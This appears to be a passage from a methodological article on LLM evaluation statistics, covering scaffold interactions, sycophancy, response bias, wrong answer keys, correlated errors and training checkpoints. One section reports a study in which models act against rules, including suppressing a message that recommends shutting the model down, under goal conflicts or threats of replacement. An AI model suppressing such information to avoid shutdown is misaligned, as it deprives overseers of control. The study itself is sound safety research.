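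These averages hide large interactions. In the sycophancy questions, a user whose background or opinion is described asks for the model's view, and an answer is safe if it doesn't simply go along with the user. The table gives the percentage of safe answers. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because an older version of Gemini had answered those questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
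| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce doesn't change the average sycophancy of the five models, but it does change how they compare. Opus 4.6 is the least sycophantic when asked directly but the third least sycophantic with map-reduce. Llama 4 looks strongly disposed to sycophancy when asked directly, but is within three points of Opus with map-reduce.

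Some of the effect of map-reduce comes from a change in format. The calls that handled the parts of a question usually left out the answer options, which were included again only in the final call. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of their lost safety, but Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss.

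Changing the format without a scaffold can also reorder the models. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 57% of the time with options and 60% without them, while Opus 4.6 gave them 42% and 75% of the time. These figures combine direct answers with answers from a scaffold that kept each question whole. GPT-5.2 was therefore the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice format, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in the open-ended one. Some of the gap between formats may come from the scoring, because a program read off the chosen option while a language model graded the open-ended answers.

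The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a follow-up, the six models answered 300 of the bias questions through a chain of four calls, with instructions to check for bias either mildly or aggressively. The mild version changed accuracy by less than four points for every model. The aggressive version lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Much of the loss came from models saying the answer could not be determined when the passage contained it. Because accuracy fell for every model but by very different amounts, the result is both a prompt effect and an interaction between prompt and model.

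A stable average can also hide errors that don't persist. On a set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce lowered the average score by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the individual results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gringras ran each question once per configuration, so some of these changes may be run noise. Most of the models ran at temperature zero, though, which should have kept run noise low.

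### One score for several benchmarks

Gringras also estimated how well a model's average safety score would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds, using the *generalizability coefficient*, G, from generalizability theory. G has the same form as the reliability formula above, but with interactions for benchmarks and configurations in place of those for prompts. The estimate of G was 0.251. If that is right, average scores from two separate sets of four benchmarks and four configurations would correlate at only about 0.25.

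The lasting differences between models had an estimated variance of 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The interactions and leftover noise added about three times as much variance to a model's average. The model-by-benchmark interaction was the largest part, at 58.8% of the random variance. That total evidently excludes the average differences between benchmarks, which were much larger. Adding benchmarks would therefore help more than adding scaffolds. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and 8 configurations.

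These results come from only five models, because the method needed complete data and Gemini had no sycophancy results. The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, with repeats allowed, so a typical draw contained only three or four different models. The estimate also varies considerably with the data and method. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include all six models, and 0 with the data before exclusions. The study is too imprecise to show whether the average is nearly useless or very good, and Gringras claims only that the result doesn't support deciding whether to release a model based on a single safety score.

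The models could have stable tendencies even if the estimate of 0.25 were precise, because the four benchmarks measure different things. A model could be reliably unbiased and also reliably sycophantic, for example. Calculating a separate G for each benchmark across many configurations would be more useful for measuring persistence.

In Gringras's breakdown of all 60,112 results, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The scaffold figure can understate the effect on individual models, because changes in opposite directions, like those of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, largely cancel out in a scaffold's average effect. The 77.6% of the variance left unexplained includes all the differences between questions in the same benchmark, because the analysis had no question effects.

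### Errors that survive a change of model or prompt

Some errors barely depend on either choice. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 models transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and used several prompting methods to have them rate seven aspects of the teaching. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much the teacher had added to the students' learning that year. They put the ratings and estimates on a common scale and measured the error as the squared difference between them.

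Hardy and Kim then fitted random effects for the transcript, the aspect of teaching, the model, the prompt and their interactions. The choice of model, prompt or both reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the errors. The models also agreed with one another more than with expert human raters, which suggests that they rate teaching by the same mistaken standard. Hardy and Kim suspect that similar training data caused this.

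Part of the result arises because the error in every rating of a lesson is measured against the same learning estimate. If a class made unusually large gains, every model that rated the lesson as average has a large error, even if nothing in the transcript could have revealed those gains. The analysis attributes such errors to the transcript, which leaves a smaller share for the model and the prompt.

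### From "the model does X" to "the model does X more under condition Z"

A single rate describes a model poorly when its behavior depends this much on the setting. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied "unsanctioned" behavior, in which a model acts on its own initiative against rules or human intentions. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one environment, the model chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and it can suppress a message that recommends shutting the model down. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 22% of its samples overall, but the rate was 89% in one environment and zero in another. The 22% therefore mostly reflects which environments were in the study and how often each was run.

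Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured how the behavior changed with 12 features of the environment. They call six of them strategic, because they affect whether the behavior would serve a goal:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the model is under threat of replacement or restriction
- whether anyone will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
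- whether its reasoning is private

Three of the other six factors are instructions about avoiding misaligned behavior, acting independently and how to reason. The remaining three are the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label that marks the model's reasoning. For each sample, the researchers set all 12 factors at random and independently of one another.

They then fitted a logistic regression:

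log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each F is the setting of one factor, and each c is the effect of that setting. The intercept, b, is a separate constant for each pair of model and environment. Like the constants in Mundlak's farm study, it accounts for everything constant about the pair, including how tempting the researchers made the environment. The regression was Bayesian, meaning the researchers started with broad assumptions about the likely values and updated them with the data.

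Suppose one model behaves in an unsanctioned way 5% of the time in some environment, and another does so 33% of the time. If a goal conflict doubles the odds for both, the rates rise to about 10% and 50%. The regression represents both changes with the same coefficient, and the intercepts account for the difference in starting rates. It shows that the behavior is more likely when there is a goal conflict, whatever the starting rate.

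Conditional results are also better for testing explanations. If a model suppresses the message about its own shutdown, it may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have built an environment that would provoke almost any misbehavior. Removing only the threat helps to separate these explanations. But if the researchers first adjusted the threatening version until the model misbehaved, regression to the mean would make the version without the threat look safer even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their environments because the first versions produced almost no unsanctioned behavior. To limit this bias, they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

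The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, and instructions about acting independently. When stated goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect on a model in a given environment, they increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time. This consistency makes them the study's best candidates for a general tendency. Whether the action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions for their consequences. However, the goal conflict often took up several paragraphs of the environment, while the signs of whether the action would work were subtler.

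Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behavior, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Like the 21% in *EigenBench*, these shares depend on what the researchers chose to vary and how strongly. They also depend on how often each setting appeared. For example, 75% of samples included a goal conflict, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of frequencies is the natural one.

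There was some evidence that more capable models respond more to goal conflicts, and the effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models. Much of that effect came from an environment in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. These models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned but may have been harmless caution. The regression shows that the behavior is more common under a goal conflict, but not why.

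A model that never misbehaves in an environment provides almost no information about which conditions matter there, as with the questions that drop out of conditional logit. GPT-5 had no unsanctioned behavior in 10 of the 11 environments, so nearly everything the regression can estimate about it comes from the remaining one, where it should have flagged a mistaken automated decision. Järviniemi and colleagues think some failures there were due to confusion about the task.

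Pooling the results was also difficult because the researchers had collected very different numbers of samples from each combination of model and environment. They reweighted the data so that each model counted equally and environments that were variations of the same scenario counted less, an approach they call "somewhat unprincipled". They describe an alternative that would give each model its own sensitivity to each factor and treat its sensitivity in any one environment as a random draw around that value. Thousands of samples from one environment would then count as good evidence about that environment but as only one observation of the model's general tendency. They didn't use this method because it would have needed many more environments to give precise results.

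The regression also assumes that the factors' effects add up on the log-odds scale. To check the fit, Järviniemi and colleagues ran some combinations of factors 30 times each, which let them separate run noise from variation that the conditions could in principle explain. The regression captured only about half of this explainable variation on average, even with extra details of each environment added. Much of the rest probably comes from interactions between conditions, so the effect of a goal conflict may depend on what else is in the prompt.

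## Persistent errors that come from answer habits or from the questions

A personality questionnaire might measure anxiety with statements such as "I worry about things", which a model rates from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A model that picks 5 for these statements in every run would look consistently and extremely anxious. But if it also picks 5 for "I keep my cool", its answers reflect a *response bias*, a tendency to give one kind of answer whatever the question says. This bias is a stable disposition, though not the one the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

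Errors can also recur because of the question, as when the answer key is wrong or one wrong option tempts nearly every model.

### Statements that point both ways

Questionnaires often include reversed statements, such as "I keep my cool", for which agreement indicates less of the trait being measured. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use them to separate the trait from response bias.

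Let θ be a model's level of the trait, b its response bias and m the midpoint of the scale. On forward statements, the model's average answer is θ + b. On reversed statements, a high trait level lowers the answers, so θ is mirrored around the midpoint and becomes 2m − θ. The bias still pushes in the same direction, which gives an average of 2m − θ + b. The two averages can then be solved for the two unknowns:

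trait = m + (forward average − reversed average)/2

response bias = (forward average + reversed average)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward anxiety statements and 3.4 on the reversed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait level is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages, or 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. Its response bias is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, or 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The forward statements alone would give an anxiety score of 4.2. The reversed ones alone would give 2.6, which is 3.4 flipped around the midpoint, so the same model would look calm.

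With many models, the two averages also show whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences between them. If the models differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reversed averages. If they differ mainly in response bias, the two averages will rise and fall together. In symbols,

Cov(θ + b, 2m − θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

because the terms that combine θ and b cancel. If trait and bias are also unrelated across models, and there are enough statements to average out the noise, the share of variance due to response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages. A correlation of −1 means that all the differences come from the trait, and +1 means that they all come from response bias.

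If we apply the five-part equation from earlier to the raw answers, response bias is the model effect, and the trait is an interaction between the model and the direction of the statement. When a questionnaire has only forward statements, the direction never varies, so no number of reruns can separate response bias from the trait.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a questionnaire with 300 statements about five personality traits, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers presented each statement in a new conversation, with the temperature set to zero.

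The correlation between forward and reversed averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 among the people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models. Response bias therefore accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every statement lowers the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still implies that response bias accounted for about 78–87% of the variance between models.

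More capable models had only somewhat less response bias. Among the open-weight models, it fell slightly with size, but the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25) and none was statistically significant. The proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the typical person's on two of the traits and was about twice as large on another two.

Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. This is more than a simple tendency to agree, so sycophancy doesn't readily explain the result, and Meyer and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Each model's lean was stable within a questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and behavioral tasks.

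Researchers often judge a questionnaire by whether answers to its items correlate, as they should if the items measure the same trait, but response bias can also produce this pattern. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 questionnaire scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. The more evenly a scale balanced its forward and reversed items, the less consistent the models looked, with a correlation of −0.95 (−0.41 for people). The models easily met the usual standards of consistency on scales where nearly every item pointed the same way, but their consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales. Choices between gambles had the same problem, because a habit of choosing option B looks like a preference for risk if B is always the riskier gamble.

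### Which claims this affects

These results undermine claims that one model is more neurotic, or more willing to take risks, than another when the evidence is a questionnaire with few reversed items. A high intraclass correlation across runs isn't enough to support such a claim, because the response bias is also consistent across runs.

But the 81–90% is a share of the *differences between models*. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to those differences, and response bias could explain nearly all of them even though every model had the trait. In this study the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so there is little sign of a strong shared trait. However, many of the statements, such as "I like to go to parties", hardly apply to a language model, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no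 dispositions.

The finding is also weak evidence about errors that an answering habit couldn't produce, such as recommending the wrong drug dose in an open-ended reply. It doesn't account for the model-by-word interaction that Kriegmair and Wulff found in word ratings, because a model's constant tendency to rate high or low is part of the model effect.

### Yes to both, or no to both

Models can show a similar habit on yes-or-no questions. If a model has a settled view and answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action, it should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes that action. Huang (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The study collected 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mostly in the amount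 of reasoning.

One measure of the habit adds the chance of "yes" to the approve question and the chance of "yes" to the oppose question, then subtracts 1. It is zero for a consistent model, +1 for one that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" to almost everything and scored −0.91, although some of its answers were missing.

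Reversing the order of the options splits this figure into two parts. Huang's estimates imply a score of −0.49 when "no" is printed first. The average of the two scores, −0.70, measures the lean towards the word "no". Half the difference between them, −0.21, measures the lean towards whichever option comes last.

Even then, it is unclear whether a model favors a particular word or tends to accept or reject whatever the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label went with which answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had scored −0.08 on the yes-or-no version, which is indistinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, so it leaned towards approving when asked if it approved and towards opposing when asked if it opposed. The pull also appeared with other labels and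 with more reasoning. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out the pull in the yes-or-no version, or the neutral labels may have made it stronger. Either way, a model can pass a standard check with reversed questions and still have a large response bias.

Easy questions can also hide the habit. Huang separately measured each model's view of a dilemma by having it rate both courses of action on numerical scales that varied in wording and direction. A model's verdicts on the approve and oppose questions matched when it clearly favored one course, but conflicted when it was nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, and its small average bias concealed large leans in opposite directions. A test of only clear-cut cases therefore can't show that a model is free of response bias.

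Reasoning helped some models, bringing Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero and roughly halving Luna's pull towards affirming. Free-text answers helped more generally. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and judge models from two families recorded which course each had chosen. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The recorded decisions also matched the numerical ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. So these models had fairly stable views on the dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format had partly hidden. Each comparison used at most 18 dilemmas, so the results may not carry over to other moral questions.

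No standard correction would work for every model, because the direction of the lean varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Its baseline is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where the answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions where the answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" would get 50% on an ordinary balanced test but zero on this measure.

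### Rotating the options

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions and picks A on the other 60. If the correct answers to those 60 are spread evenly over four letters, it will get 15 of them right because the answer is A. It will score 55%, and rerunning the test will produce the same 45 errors. The intraclass correlation across runs is 1, but which of the 60 unknown questions the model got wrong depended on whether the correct answer was A.

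Rotating the options reveals this. Each question appears four times, with the correct answer in each position once. The model is right all four times on the questions it knows, and only when the correct answer is at A on the rest. Counting a question as correct only if the model is right all four times gives a score of 40%, which is the share of questions it knows. Under this rule, a model that guesses has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing a question, whichever letters it prefers.

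The rule is strict with inconsistent models. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each rotation would pass only 66% of the time. For a study of persistence, running each rotation several times is better because it lets researchers separate the effect of the letter from run noise.

When several models get the same group of questions wrong, the cause may be a shared preference for certain answer letters rather than a shared gap in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) used 24 models and 500 MMLU questions to look for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in overall skill would produce. The strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer. After the options were reordered, a question's place in the grouping correlated with that of other questions whose correct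 answer now had the same letter (0.60 to 0.64), but hardly with its own earlier place (−0.06 to 0.16).

Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies with the original order. Under the all-four-correct rule, only borderline evidence of shared structure remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of closely related models.

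Ali also looked at repeated runs of individual models. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so it can't make the model get two questions wrong in the same runs and right in the others. This pattern didn't appear in 12 sets of independent runs. It did appear when every question in a run shared a random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. A draw that favors answer B on one question can then favor B on others. Sharing solved examples had a similar effect.

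This matters for the standard errors discussed earlier, which assume that chance affects each question separately. Repeating a run with the same seed would be worse, because it could reproduce the noise and make it look persistent.

A statistical model can sometimes replace rotating the answer options. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed how 189 models divided their probability among the options of 31,554 questions. Their equation estimates how attractive each option is to models of a given ability and how strongly each model prefers each position. These two effects can be separated because a model's position preferences stay the same across questions, while an attractive option gets more probability from many models. This method requires much less computation than rotating the options of every question, but it can't detect a position preference that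 arises only on certain questions.

### Wrong keys and tempting options

Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a review of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were invalid as scored. Roughly 28 of those had grading problems, where the scoring program could mishandle a correct answer, one was ambiguous, and one had the wrong answer key. A model would be marked wrong on many such questions in every run, even though it had answered them correctly.

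Comparing models can help find wrong answer keys, because on hard questions stronger models choose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones if the key is correct and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026) turned this into a test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using 114 models and about 21,000 questions. For each question, they fitted two curves relating a model's ability to its probability of matching the key. As ability increases, the first curve approaches one and the second approaches zero. The better the second curve fits compared with the first, the more suspect the key is.

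A language model judged that 95% of the 200 most suspect questions had wrong answer keys. It used the opinions of several other strong models, so a misconception shared by all of them could have inflated that figure. One wrong key marked as correct a statement that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to automatic labeling rules and to older datasets whose mistakes new benchmarks had copied.

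Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the answer keys identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark's data or on something derived from it. Answers that are persistently marked correct can therefore be misleading too.

Looking for questions where most models disagree with the key works less well as a way to find wrong keys. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, picked out questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. Of the questions it checked, 23.8% had a wrong key, but 65.4% had a correct one, so in most cases those models had chosen the same wrong option.

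When every model fails a question, the cause may lie in the models or in the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 3,076 medical questions, and all 12 missed 107 of them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that 15 models all missed five of 305 multiple-choice questions. In two of the five, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more concrete answer. Another depended on a document the models weren't given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Only the reluctance to choose "both" or "none" looks much like a disposition of the models, and it is an answering habit rather than a gap in legal knowledge.

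### Mistakes that models have in common

Models agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by choosing at random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

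Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judge other models' answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini.

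Similar training data could explain this, since models that learn from the same web pages may pick up the same misconceptions. But agreement on a wrong answer can also come from a tempting option or a wrong key, and wrong keys could produce part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and every model gives the right answer to those 30. Two weak models each make another 370 errors and two strong models each make another 30, all independently. The weak models will choose the same "wrong" option in about 45% of their shared errors. The strong models will do so in about 98% of theirs, even though they have no misconceptions in common, because nearly all their shared errors are on questions with wrong keys.

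Adding a second model's opinion helps less when the models share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) quantifies this with a formula similar to the one for the reliability of repeated runs. When k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. The nine models in the study had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth only 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In about half of these unanimous errors, the models wrongly chose the label "contradiction", so a shared response bias may be partly responsible.

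Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of correlation from the effect of accuracy. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving the error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

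Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. Using a model from a different family to check another model's answers therefore did little to prevent shared errors in this study.

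In their own answers, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because of a response bias toward "yes". When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that it answered "yes" as often as its classifier did, the figure fell to 13.3%.

They also paired each false claim with its opposite, much as a questionnaire pairs forward and reversed statements. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" contradicts itself, and may just be inclined to say "yes". If it accepts only the false claim, its error is consistent, which is better evidence of a mistaken belief. Consistent errors are also harder to detect, because doing so requires knowing which claim is true.

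### What question effects remove

Question effects in the five-part equation absorb anything that shifts every model's error rate on a question by the same amount, but not errors that only some of the models share. Suppose models E1 and E2 come from the same family, and F and G are unrelated to them or to each other. The table gives all four models' long-run error rates.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
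|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Model E2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Model F | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Model G | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Question 1 is equally hard for all four models, so the question effect explains the whole pattern and every interaction is zero. On question 3, F's interaction is 0.7 − 0.25 = +0.45. E1 and E2 have the same error rate on question 2 as F has on question 3, but their interactions are only +0.3, because two failing models raise the question's average more than one does. The analysis also treats these as two separate peculiarities, although E1 and E2 may have learned a single error from the same training.

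Adding more models from the same family makes this worse. With eight models from family E, the average on question 2 would be 0.58. The interaction for each family E model would shrink to +0.12, while F and G would each have −0.48. The family's error would look mostly like the result of a hard question, and F and G would look unusually good at that question.

One solution is to add a family-by-question effect, which captures errors that relatives share and leaves the ordinary interaction for errors specific to one model. This requires several families with at least two models each. Another solution is to keep only one model from each group of close relatives, as Ali did with successive releases and fine-tuned versions of the same size. Both depend on knowing which models are related, which can't always be inferred from company names. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from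 the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement linking the two. Land and Bikel instead left out models whose results were too highly correlated with those of another model in their set.

Question effects don't fully remove the effect of wrong answer keys either. If a strong model matches a wrong key 2% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, their recorded error rates are 98% and 60%. The average is 79%, so the strong model is 19 percentage points above it and the weak model is 19 points below. If the models had equal overall error rates, these gaps would be their interactions with the question. Because the strong model makes fewer errors elsewhere, the interactions are even larger. The strong model would therefore appear to have a persistent weakness on a question it nearly always gets right.

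A zero interaction also doesn't mean that a model has no disposition to fail. All four models in the table might get question 1 wrong because they learned the same false fact. Since they all make the error, comparing them can't reveal its cause. An expert could check the answer key, and researchers could ask about the same fact in new questions, without the original options. If the models still get it wrong, a shared mistaken belief becomes the more likely explanation.

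## Following errors through training checkpoints and random seeds

A language model's weights depend partly on chance, because a random seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the training text. If developers repeated the training with a different seed, the new model might correctly answer a question that the first model always got wrong. Rerunning the first model would never reveal this, because every run uses the same weights.

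Checkpoints have different weights, but they aren't separate models either. Each one develops out of the one before, so the checkpoints of one training run form a single lineage. Persistence can therefore mean different things, depending on what the researcher repeats. (A *run* is still one sampled answer, while a *training run* is the whole process that produces a model.)

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What a recurring error shows |
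|---|---|---|
| Runs of one checkpoint | The random choice of words | These weights tend to produce the error |
| Checkpoints of one training run | The weights, step by step | Further training did not remove the error |
| Training runs with different seeds | The starting weights and the order of the text | This way of training tends to produce the error |

None of these findings implies another. A checkpoint may fail a question every time it is run, and the next checkpoint may always get it right. A mistake may last from early on to the end of one training run and never appear in a second. The same mistake may also appear early in every training run and disappear later.

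### Why one training run is not enough

Suppose developers train a model three times with different seeds and measure its error rate on one question at three checkpoints.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Training run 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Training run 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Training lowers the error rate by 0.3 on average, but by 0.6 in training run 1. The extra 0.3 is specific to that run, so anyone who saw only run 1 would overestimate the average effect.

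A single training run gives one error rate per checkpoint. That rate combines the effect of training time, which all runs share, with this run's departure from that shared effect. Sampling more answers makes the error rate more precise but does not separate the two.

Even with several training runs, more than one thing changes with training time. Later checkpoints have been trained on more text, but developers also usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which makes each update move the weights less. An error that stops changing near the end may be a stable disposition, or it may persist only because the weights have almost stopped moving.

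### A lasting part, a fading part and fresh noise

An error rate that changes during training can still have a part that lasts. The *permanent-transitory model*, which economists use for earnings, splits each result as follows:

result = average at that checkpoint + lasting part + fading part + fresh noise

fading part = φ × fading part at the previous checkpoint + new shock

The lasting part is a constant for each question. It might be a false belief that the model never loses. φ is the share of the fading part that remains from one checkpoint to the next. This part might be a confusion that one stretch of training text introduces and later text gradually corrects.

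Suppose a model answers each question once at every checkpoint and gets about 14% wrong, so its pass-or-fail results have a variance of 0.12. The lasting part accounts for 0.04 of this, the fading part for 0.03 and fresh noise for 0.05. Suppose also that φ is 0.5. The *autocovariance* is the covariance across questions between results at two checkpoints a given number of steps apart.

| Steps apart | Lasting part | Fading part | Fresh noise | Autocovariance |
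|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00375 | 0 | 0.04375 |
| Very many | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Noise at one checkpoint is unrelated to noise at another, so it adds nothing to the covariance between different checkpoints. The fading part's contribution halves with every step between them. The covariance therefore levels off at 0.04, which is the variance of the lasting part.

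Rerunning one checkpoint would give a different picture. If all the fresh noise is run noise, two runs of the same checkpoint have a covariance of 0.07, because they share the fading part as well as the lasting one. Over 40% of what looks persistent across those runs would disappear with further training. (Some of the 0.05 could instead come from changes in the weights that last for only one checkpoint. Two runs at every checkpoint would separate these from run noise.)

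The declines in the autocovariances identify the other quantities. The decline is 0.0075 between one step and two, and 0.00375 between two and three. The ratio of the second decline to the first is φ, or 0.5. The fading variance is then 0.0075/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.03, which leaves 0.04 for the lasting part.

This calculation needs at least four checkpoints because there are four unknowns. With three, the same figures also fit a model with no lasting part, a fading variance of 0.064, noise of 0.056 and 86% of the fading part surviving each step. A fourth checkpoint hardly helps to distinguish the two explanations, because they predict autocovariances of 0.044 and 0.041 at three steps apart, and the standard error with 1,000 questions is about 0.006. At ten steps apart they predict 0.040 and 0.015, a difference that is much easier to detect.

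Saving checkpoints more often does not make up for covering a shorter stretch of training. If the checkpoints were ten times closer together, about 93% of the fading part would remain from one checkpoint to the next, and the first three autocovariances between different checkpoints would be 0.068, 0.066 and 0.064. More than a third of each figure would come from the fading part, but the decline is so slow that the figures could be mistaken for a constant level. The model also assumes that the variances and φ stay the same throughout training, which is a poor assumption for the beginning.

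In a single training run, the lasting part of the errors includes each question's difficulty, which other runs may share. If there are several runs, one can subtract each question's average error rate across runs at the same checkpoint. The autocovariances of the remainders show how long errors specific to one run last.

### When a "fixed" effect changes

Giving each question one constant for the whole of training misses any tendency toward error that fades as training continues. If a model always fails a question in the first half of its checkpoints and always gets it right in the second half, the constant is an error rate of 50%, even though the actual rate at every checkpoint is either 100% or 0%.

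Drift can also distort estimates of what causes errors. Millimet and Bellemare (2025), in *On the (Mis) Use of the Fixed Effects Estimator*, work out what happens when a trait that the constants should absorb changes slowly. Suppose an answer's length has no effect on errors, but each unit of confusion about the question adds one unit to the length and one to an error score. Confusion accounts for half the variance in length, and 90% of the confusion carries over from each checkpoint to the next. The rest of the variation in length is new at every checkpoint.

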